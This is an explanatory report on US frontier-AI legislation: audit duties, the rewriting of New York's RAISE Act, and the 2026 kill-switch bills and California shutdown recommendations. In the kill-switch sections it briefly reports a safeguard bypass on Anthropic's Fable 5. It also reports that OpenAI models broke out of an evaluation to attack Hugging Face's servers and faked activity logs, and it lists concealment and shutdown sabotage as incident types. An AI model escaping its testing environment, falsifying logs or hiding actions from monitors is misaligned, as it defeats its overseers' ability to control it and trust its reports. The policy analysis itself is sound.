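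The governor's order set deadlines for both laws. The agency must publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027. By December 1, 2027, a month before Illinois's audit duty begins, it must complete the first set of tasks under AB 1405, presumably including the register, and start on the next. Illinois does not require its auditors to be on California's register, but being listed might help a firm prove the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires.

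### Impact assessments in Colorado and Texas

An impact assessment is a company's own written analysis of how an AI system might harm people. It is less demanding than an audit because no outsider has to take part, but lawmakers in Colorado and Texas abandoned impact assessment requirements too.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to complete an assessment every year. Lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that does not require the assessments.

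An early Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for high-risk systems. HB 149, the act that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, dropped this requirement and took effect in January 2026. It bans certain intentional misuses of AI and lets the attorney general demand information about a system after a complaint, so a company may not have to explain its system to anyone until someone objects to it.

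### Whether standards have to come first

The most common objection to mandatory audits is that nobody has settled how to do them. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They said the field lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for such complex work. The committee inferred that the lack of this framework was the main obstacle, rather than a lack of interest in audits.

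That inference may be too generous, because the letter opposed AB 1405, the bill meant to supply rules of conduct for auditors. TechNet also opposed SB 813, and the Chamber opposed it unless McNerney amended it. TechNet pointed to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face conflicting "best practices". The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could judge standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field, and preferred established bodies that convene thousands of experts over many years. But if audits must wait for standards from those bodies, no audit duty could begin for a long time.

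The objection is stronger against the Illinois text. "Generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial accounting, and those standards give little guidance on judging whether a company has properly tested a model's ability to evade control. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, said it was unclear what an audit would be based on, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). TechNet's Ninia Linero told senators that the bill would have private firms making "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

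Supporters reply that standards develop once the law requires audits. Anthropic argued in 2024 that it was not yet obvious what to test AI systems against, and that the way to find out was to build a trial system and learn from it. The history of financial auditing offers some support for this view. US law began requiring audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public in 1933, but the accounting profession did not formally adopt its auditing standards until the late 1940s. The comparison is imperfect because licensed accountants had already been auditing companies for decades by 1933.

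Auditors are scarce partly because the audit requirement is missing. SB 53's requirement was set to start in 2030 to give auditing firms time to grow, but lawmakers removed it in less than two months. Firms have little reason to hire specialists for a market that lawmakers may cancel. There would also be few audits at first, since few companies both train models at this scale and earn more than $500 million a year. Auditors would likely come from small firms that only evaluate AI and from large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG, according to a description quoted by Beecher Local.

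Kudon complained that startups would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers. The revenue threshold mostly resolves this problem for now. Kudon told Schweikert that $500 million was "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, so more companies would cross the threshold in time. That is probably true, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor.

Leaks are a harder problem, because an auditor may see trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. Illinois lets a developer make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits should make leaks less likely, but they could also weaken the audit. Auditors normally keep the evidence for their conclusions, and an auditor who could not copy a document might struggle to defend a critical finding if the company disputed it.

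Some recent proposals would have outsiders judge more than compliance. In June 2026 Anthropic called for binding rules under which an independent evaluator would have access to a developer's most capable models, give its own view of the risks and publish its concerns. That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organization twice a year to assess whether the company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows the act. An Illinois auditor does not have to assess whether the framework is adequate, so it could give a clean report to a company that follows a poor one.

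## New York's RAISE Act: rewritten after it passed

New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement while the legislature was still debating it, and it was weakened much further after both chambers had passed it. The bill they passed on June 12, 2025 barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December on condition that lawmakers replace its text. The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, omits this ban and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth.

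### How a governor can rewrite a bill

New York's governor cannot edit an ordinary bill, but in practice she can approve it in exchange for later changes, as the watchdog group Reinvent Albany explains in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”*. Her staff send the sponsors a marked-up text, known as a redline. If the two sides agree, she signs the original bill and lawmakers later change it through a chapter amendment. The changes can be technical or alter the bill's basic intent.

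Sponsors negotiate because the governor can veto their bills. An override takes a two-thirds vote, and Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) called one unlikely because no party held two-thirds of the Senate seats. Delay also helps the governor. By custom, the legislature does not deliver a bill until she asks for it, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post by a supporter of the act. She then has ten days to act on it, not counting Sundays. According to the post, the RAISE Act was one of only five bills that Hochul had not yet requested on December 9.

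Chapter amendments are common. The legislature passed 856 bills in 2025, and Hochul vetoed 140 and negotiated changes to 88 more, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). It is harder to find out how often she replaces a bill's whole text.

The dates below come mainly from two bill trackers, Open States and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

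| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 27, 2025 | Senator Andrew Gounardes introduces the bill in the Senate; Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsors it in the Assembly |
| June 12 | Both chambers pass it |
| December 9 | The legislature delivers the bill, and Hochul sends back a redline |
| December 19 | Hochul signs the June text and announces the agreed changes |
| January 6, 2026 | Lawmakers introduce the Assembly version of the chapter amendment, A9449 |
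| March 11 | The Assembly passes the Senate version, S8828 |
| March 27 | Hochul signs S8828 |
| January 1, 2027 | The amended act takes effect |

The redline crossed out the entire bill. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul wanted to replace it with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. One source described her message as "Take it or leave it". She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

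*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval memo, in which she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and promised "certain clarifications". S8828 goes further, repealing the whole article that the RAISE Act had created and replacing it with a new one. The San Francisco Public Press counted 455 lines in the new version, more than twice the length of the original.

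In Montana, public descriptions lagged behind the text, but in New York they included changes that were not yet in the bill. On the day Hochul signed it, the sponsors used the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) to announce a new oversight office and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill she signed created no such office and set a maximum fine of $30 million.

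The original act, including its bar on deployment, may have been in force for eight days if it and the amendment are read literally. It was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after it was signed. Gounardes's spokesperson had told the San Francisco Public Press that if the amendment wasn't finished by then, lawmakers "are not doing our jobs correctly". But the amendment reached Hochul on March 20, and she signed it a week later.

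### What changed between the two texts

The table compares the bill both chambers passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the Senate's text of S8828.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No equivalent |
| Main document | "Safety and security protocol" | "Frontier AI framework" |
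| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Not specifically covered |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | The attorney general may seek an injunction | No injunction clause |
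| Oversight | Attorney general and the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general still sues |

The bar on deployment was the act's strongest clause, and SB 1047 had contained a similar one. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and that its safeguards often fail. Under the June text, the developer could not have released the model, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. Under the final text, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own framework. If it committed in that framework to withhold such a model, releasing it is a breach, with a fine of up to $1 million, but if it committed only to have senior managers review the results, it can release the model after that review.

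Industry lobbyists called the bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk vague, according to WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025). In response, Bores cited tobacco companies that kept selling cigarettes after they knew smoking caused cancer. "If their own testing shows that one of their models poses an unreasonable risk," he said, AI companies shouldn't release it. But the clause didn't mention the company's own testing, so a court could have found a breach even if the developer's tests had found nothing wrong. The lobbyists' objection was therefore reasonable, and lawmakers could have addressed it by limiting the clause to risks shown by the developer's own tests, as Bores had described it.

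The June text's ban on deploying dangerous models was also broader than most accounts suggest. The text defined "deploy" to include using a model, with exceptions for training and testing, so the ban would have covered a company that used a dangerous model only within its own business. The final text defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else.

#### Protocols and frameworks

As first passed, the bill required a company to write a "protocol" describing protections that would, if they worked, "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm." The rewritten law instead requires a "framework" describing how the company handles ten subjects, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and its response to critical safety incidents. A company with weak protections can meet this requirement by describing them accurately.

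The final text is firmer than the June text in one respect. It requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and lists failure to do so as grounds for a fine. The June text required a developer to "implement" its protocol, so a company that adopted one properly and ignored it a year later could have argued that it had met the requirement.

#### Who is covered

A revenue threshold excludes companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., a startup with no revenue that may be training very large models. Under the final text, such a company would not need a framework. It would still have to publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but, as under SB 53, it would face no fine under the act for failing to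 do either.

The revenue test brings in other companies, though. If computing gets cheap enough for a large technology company to train a frontier-scale model for $60 million, only the final text would cover that model, not the June text.

The June clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, was aimed at companies such as China's DeepSeek. After the redline removed it, one of Lapowsky's sources complained, "They just let China off the hook". That probably overstates the clause's reach, because the June text applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that had distilled one model for $6 million and trained nothing else would have been exempt under both versions.

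#### Fines and the new office

Hochul's memo does not explain the cut in fines. Lawmakers could have made the duties more specific without lowering them from $10 million to $1 million. The loss of the injunction clause may matter less than it seems, because the final text preserves remedies under other laws and New York's attorney general can already seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law, though a single dangerous release might not count as repeated illegality.

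The final act adds an office that can write regulations and consider new reporting requirements without another bill. Large developers pay the office's costs and must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This ban depends on whether the developer has filed the statement, not on whether its model is dangerous.

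#### No shutdown clause in any version

The RAISE Act never included a shutdown requirement. None of its three texts (the one introduced in the New York State Senate, the June text and S8828) requires developers to be able to shut down a model or grants the power to order a shutdown.

The injunction came closest to a shutdown requirement. Deploying a model included using it or making it available, so a court order to stop deploying a model already on the market would in effect have required the developer to withdraw it. The order would not have affected copies other people had downloaded, and the developer would not have had to prepare for it in advance.

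Lawmakers took a yearly audit and whistleblower protections out of the bill before the June vote. The law firm Cooley's comparison of the two laws, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, lists both among the provisions that the later amendment removed. Cooley seems to have used the introduced text for parts of its comparison, though it gives the fines from the June version.

### What lawmakers won back

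The two sides were at first deadlocked, as reported in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. Hochul treated the redline as her best offer, and the sponsors would not accept it. In the days before the signing they got several changes:

- The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents came back, and the clock can start from a reasonable belief that one has happened.
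- Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, where California asks how it "approaches" them.
- The maximum fine for repeat violations is $3 million. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).
- The new office has broader powers than its California counterpart.

The power to make rules is probably the most valuable, because the office can use it to ask for information that nobody thought to request in 2025. The office could hardly use it to restore the bar on deployment, since its rules have to implement the act as it now stands.

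Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". That was defensible in December 2025, but the law exceeded California's by much less than he and Bores had intended. Illinois has since gone further on audits.

The two legislators could win concessions from a governor with veto power partly because the redline offered them very little. The largest developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so copying it would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". Sponsors who believed that could refuse the redline without giving up much.

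Hochul also had reasons to avoid a veto. She wanted New York's approach to be a national model, polls showed 84 percent of New Yorkers supporting the bill, and President Trump had just signed an order against state AI laws. In October, people close to the process had told Transformer that they thought an outright veto was unlikely.

The procedure also helped the sponsors. Once Hochul signed the original bill, only the legislature could change it, so if the amendment failed, she would be left with the text she had objected to. She therefore needed terms that both chambers would pass in the new year. The sponsors were unlikely to break a deal, since they would need her signature on future bills, but she had a reason to offer one they could defend to their colleagues. None of the reports shows which of these pressures influenced her.

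### What lobbying explains

Days after the June vote on the RAISE Act, industry groups were asking Governor Hochul to veto it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025). In December, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one.

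The American Innovators Network, the startup coalition that later criticized Illinois's audit clause, ran the best-documented campaign. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the coalition. Using state disclosures and advertising records, Transformer found that the coalition had contracts with lobbying firms worth more than $250,000 and had spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times.

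Election money was much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums), had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It began running advertisements against Bores, then a candidate for Congress, the same week Hochul sent the redline. One person who had read the redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

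Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that the investor Ron Conway, who supports the super PAC, and the industry association Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul. But Bores had also co-hosted one in October, which raised nearly $250,000 for her. Dayen's sources suggested that she delayed acting on the bill to collect donations from both sides. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

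The RAISE Act was rewritten even though 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favor, by the San Francisco Public Press's count. In a December 12 letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media, urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed.

The best evidence of industry influence is that Tech:NYC asked for the change Hochul later made. After California enacted SB 53, a representative of the group told *The New York Times* that it wanted the RAISE Act to resemble the California law more closely. About two months later, Hochul's redline copied that law. The record links industry to this change more closely than to the removal of Montana's shutdown duty or California's decision to leave one out of SB 53. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked the governor and welcomed the alignment with SB 53.

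Even so, the companies that wanted a veto did not get one, and the redline apparently went further than Tech:NYC had sought. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and the redline dropped that wording too. Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to what a company wants, since Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, which it endorsed.

### Other explanations for the same changes

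Industry wanted nearly every change Hochul made, so the changes are weak evidence of why she made them. Some could have been corrections to vague drafting. The June text relied on words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable", and the final text gives companies a more definite list of things to write down. Vague drafting would explain the change to the framework clause fairly well and the change to the deployment ban to some extent, but it would not explain the change to the fines.

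Hochul may also have wanted consistent rules for her own reasons. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* reports that in September 2025, before the fundraisers Dayen describes, she said it was hard when different states had different rules. Industry had been making the same argument since the summer, so she could have been expressing her own view, the industry's or both.

Federal pressure is another possible explanation. Trump's executive order of December 11 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. It also threatens states' federal broadband funding, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Lawsuits and lost funding could make a state law expensive to keep, even though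 an executive order cannot repeal it.

Hochul sent her redline two days before the order, so the order itself cannot have prompted it, but she may have been expecting one, since Trump had said that week that he would sign it. Hochul acknowledged to reporters that federal action was part of her decision, WSKG reported. It could have encouraged her to copy California, which answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, or to sign a bill at all, which showed that New York would not give in. Copying California may not have protected the law, if that was her hope. DWT considers both states' laws prime targets for a federal challenge, and in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

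The sponsors chose to make some of the earlier changes. Bores told MultiState that he dropped the whistleblower section because New York's labor law already covered most or all of it. Before the June vote, lawmakers also replaced maximum fines of 5 and 15 percent of a developer's computing costs with the flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The flat maximums equal the percentage-based ones for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing, and are lower for any developer that has spent more. Bores had shown drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill and received "very substantive engagement" from some, so a change he chose to make could also have been one they suggested.

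That explanation does not account for the main changes made after passage. Gounardes confirmed to the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view". He also said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. His account is good evidence that Hochul's office demanded the rewrite and that lobbyists were active at the time, but he could not know what persuaded the governor.

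The evidence that industry influenced the bill's content is therefore fairly strong, because industry argued for copying California and Hochul adopted that position over the sponsors' objections. The claim that donations or fear of the super PAC caused her decision rests on timing and anonymous guesses.

Dated drafts from the governor's office would show whether the plan to copy California came before the fundraisers, the attack advertisements and Trump's announcement. Memos from state agencies would help test the drafting explanation, especially if officials had called the bar on deployment unworkable before lobbyists did. Comparing the redline with lobbyists' wording would not help much, because both drew on SB 53.

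If Hochul often uses chapter amendments to replace whole bills that no industry has fought, lobbying explains less of what happened to the RAISE Act. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* estimates that finding out how often she makes substantial changes to bills would take about a week of work.

Some of the evidence may never become public. California officials refused to release Wiener's correspondence with industry about SB 53, under an exemption for lawmakers' letters. Bragg and Garber (2026) report in *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule* that Hochul declined in early 2026 to join New York's public campaign funding program. Staying out also let her campaign avoid a rule on disclosing fundraisers, they report.

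## The shutdown proposals of 2026 in Congress and California

None of the frontier-model laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted in 2025 and 2026 requires a company to be able to shut down a model. Two bills in Congress and a set of recommendations in California revived the idea in the second half of 2026, but none of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | Shutdown capability duty | Shutdown order power | Status |
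|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Yes, through an agency rule | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Introduced in the House; no recorded vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Yes | None; the company decides | One senator blocked quick passage in September |
| California's November recommendations | Yes, as a verified "protocol" | The state, in an emergency | Would need a bill |

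### Why the idea returned

In June 2026, the US government caused two AI models to go offline, though no statute gave it the power to order a shutdown. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded by placing export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. The department issued the order on June 12 and lifted it on June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

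The shutdown was a side effect of an export law. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. The order also worked only because Anthropic could cut off its users, and no law required it to have that ability. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the AI Kill Switch Act would close this gap.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced that bill on July 23, the same week OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in. News reports connected the two events, but the break-in probably affected the bill's publicity more than its wording. The House text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

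### Which companies H.R. 9917 covers

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at market prices. A company has duties if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

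California's SB 53 also uses a $500 million threshold, but counts all of a company's revenue. A large technology company that had just started selling its first frontier model could therefore be a "large" developer in California but have no duties under the federal bill.

The sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Lieu, 2026), describes the bill as applying to developers, but the bill's definition covers operators. That could include a software company that builds a popular product on someone else's model. Such a company could cut off its own customers but could not shut down the underlying model, so it is unclear what the duty would require of it. A developer that only publishes weights for download might have no duties, since a download is not obviously similar to a hosted service.

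The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the national security risks and the way companies release model weights. It could include developers of open models, or exclude most companies, without another vote in Congress. Roll Call reported that the agency would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text does not list the definition of an incident among those the agency may update.

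### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would have to write a rule requiring each covered company to "maintain a technical capability" to stop running its model, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Companies would not have this duty until the rule took effect. The bill gives the agency 90 days to write the rule but has no provision for a late rule. The agency would then have another 90 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build the capability before receiving any advice on how it should work.

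Unlike SB 1047, H.R. 9917 does not mention stopping a model's training, although the phrase "shut down such technology" might include it. It also does not limit the duty to copies the company controls. Wiener needed several rewrites to settle that point in California, and Congress could face the same dispute about open models.

The press release also says that companies would have to be able to "throttle" their systems, meaning slow them down. Under the bill, however, the agency must only consider requiring throttling and other graduated measures, such as disabling one capability of a model or moving the services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. These measures could matter a great deal to a hospital that relied on the model, but the agency could decide not to require them.

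The bill does not require companies to test their switches. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page encouraging people to phone Congress, wrongly describes it as requiring testing before deployment. Unlike the inaccurate descriptions of Montana's bill, which matched an earlier version, this one does not match the bill even as introduced.

### When the government could order a shutdown

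The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The bill lists these incidents:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
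- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A covered incident requires harm only under the clause on deaths and damage, so Tom's Hardware described the power too narrowly when it reported that the department could act when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm". The press release described it too broadly, as a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", because the Secretary could not order the shutdown of even an extremely dangerous model unless it had caused a covered incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI applauds bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a supporter's statement, correctly says that the order comes after a serious incident.

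The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on graduated measures, which concerns what companies must be able to do. If officials learned that a model was likely to attack a power grid the next day, they could not order a shutdown for that reason alone. They would have to find that the model had already done something that qualified as a covered incident, such as hiding its plans from a monitor.

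The order must be proportionate to the incident, so it may require less than a full shutdown. A company that receives one must preserve the model's weights and activity data, and tell users how the order might affect them. Because the weights are preserved, the company could start the model again later, so the "kill switch" in the bill's title is closer to a pause.

### The June and July events under the bill

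The Secretary probably could not have used H.R. 9917 against Anthropic's models in June, so the government would still have had to rely on export controls. Researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then done what they asked. Reports of the episode describe no mass deaths, no interference with a shutdown and no concealment by the model. The bill's definition of loss of control covers unauthorized changes to safety restrictions only when the AI system itself makes them.

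It is less clear whether the July incident would count. The text covers an event only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", an exclusion that Tom's Hardware also reported. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said publicly that the break-in happened "during an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking ability, which sounds like structured testing.

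The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the models had left theirs. Hugging Face, a third party, had not agreed to any test that included an attack on its live servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or say that it must be controlled. The bill's wording seems to favor OpenAI, while its purpose seems to favor the government. SB 53's exclusion is narrower and covers only an evaluation designed to make the model deceive its developer.

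If the exclusion did not apply, the faked activity logs that METR found would probably meet the concealment clause. Unlike California under SB 53, the government would not have to show any increase in catastrophic risk. Loss of control would be harder to establish, because the models were apparently still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI had not released one of the models, so it could also argue that it had not made that model available to anyone. The best reading is probably that a company qualifies through its commercial models and then has duties for all its large systems, but the bill does not say so clearly.

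The bill therefore might not have allowed an order in either of the cases that drew attention to it. Lawmakers could fix the testing problem by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment. That would still protect ordinary safety research, because developers would not have to report a model for misbehaving in a sealed test.

### Challenging an order and paying the fines

The Secretary would have five days to answer a company's request for reconsideration, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during that time. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The court could presumably pause the order during its review, but the bill does not mention this. The bill also sets no maximum length for an order and no test for when the Secretary must lift one.

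After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaching the section, including by having no shutdown capability. The maximum for disobeying an order would be $20 million a day. For a company that earned just $500 million a year from its system, fines at the higher maximum would equal a year of that revenue in 25 days, and fines at the lower maximum in 250 days. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

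One exception could weaken these fines. A breach caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form or a faulty log, but a company whose switch failed during an emergency could also call the failure a technical defect and claim 30 days to repair it. Congress could prevent this by making the exception unavailable once the Secretary has issued an order.

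According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, H.R. 9917 had at least eleven cosponsors by October 5, including Moran and one other Republican, but had not received a roll-call vote. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Lieu will have to introduce a new bill.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the Senate that his bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use the switch, he said, and the bill included no power to order a shutdown. On September 16 he asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate act without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

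Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He worried that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected this because another study could delay action further. Bolt (2026) sided with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, a column for the conservative site Townhall.

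The strength of Paul's objection depends on what counts as an "advanced" model. A threshold based on training cost, like the one in H.R. 9917, would exclude a small program that checks prescriptions, but it might still cover a prescription tool built on a frontier model. Congress could address his example by putting the duty on whoever runs the underlying model, so that the doctor or software company would not need a separate switch.

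Kennedy warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, possibly beyond human control. This would probably begin inside a developer's laboratory, before the developer had sold anything. If the duty applied only to models for sale, it could start too late to prevent this.

*John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) made the defeat sound more final than it was. Paul blocked a shortcut, and the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way, though that seemed unlikely. The day before Paul's objection, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill, Senator Josh Hawley's AI safety bill or a proposed ban on superintelligence.

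Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed that ban on September 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would forbid companies to develop such systems, whereas Kennedy and Lieu would allow development to continue if someone could stop the resulting system.

### California's order and recommendations

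Two days after Paul's objection, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which called for a wider definition of critical safety incidents and directed the Government Operations Agency to advise him on "the creation of a 'kill switch' for frontier models". The kill switch request revived part of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

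The Governor of California justified the order by citing apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures, in some cases without anyone noticing for months. The governor also cited calls for stricter regulation from people in the industry, including company leaders, and blamed the president and congressional leaders for the lack of federal action.

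The order required the agency to consider having an independent verification organization check "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked. SB 813 lets the state certify organizations of this kind. H.R. 9917 has no such ongoing independent check. But the order put duties only on state agencies, so it did not require any company to build a switch.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California, it recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed" and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes mandatory safety standards, independent testing both during training and before release, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

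These are recommendations, and no company has to follow them unless lawmakers turn them into law. This is easy to miss in the governor's announcement, which lists "NEW: Emergency shutdown authority" near the top and says that the state's framework "is getting even stronger". The headline of CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) is similarly dramatic, but the article's summary correctly calls the proposals policy recommendations.

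The wording also changed between September and November. The order used the term "kill switch", which suggests a working mechanism, while the governor's summary of the report refers to "protocols", which could be documents. The word "verified" makes the recommendation much stronger than Montana's written policy if the verifier must test the shutdown, not just read the plan.

In another respect, the report goes further than SB 1047, because it would let the state make shutdown decisions that the bill left to developers and, in some cases, courts. The governor's summary does not define an emergency or name the official who would order a shutdown. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

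Newsom will leave office before the Legislature is likely to act. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

### Objections to shutdown powers

A switch that can stop a widely used model could attract attackers, because whoever controlled it could cut hospitals, banks and government offices off from the model at once. H.R. 9917 reduces this danger by leaving the switch with the company, so the government could order a shutdown but not carry it out. An attacker could still break into the company or forge an order. The agency could include safeguards against both in its rule, but the bill does not require this.

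The incident definitions are also vague. An AI agent that misunderstands its task and books the wrong flight might be pursuing a goal nobody intended. Read literally, that could be a loss-of-control scenario, which the company would have to report within 15 days and which could justify an order. The requirement that orders be proportionate should prevent a shutdown over such a mistake, but it would not reduce the reporting. A severity threshold would help, provided it was lower than SB 53's, which requires death or injury.

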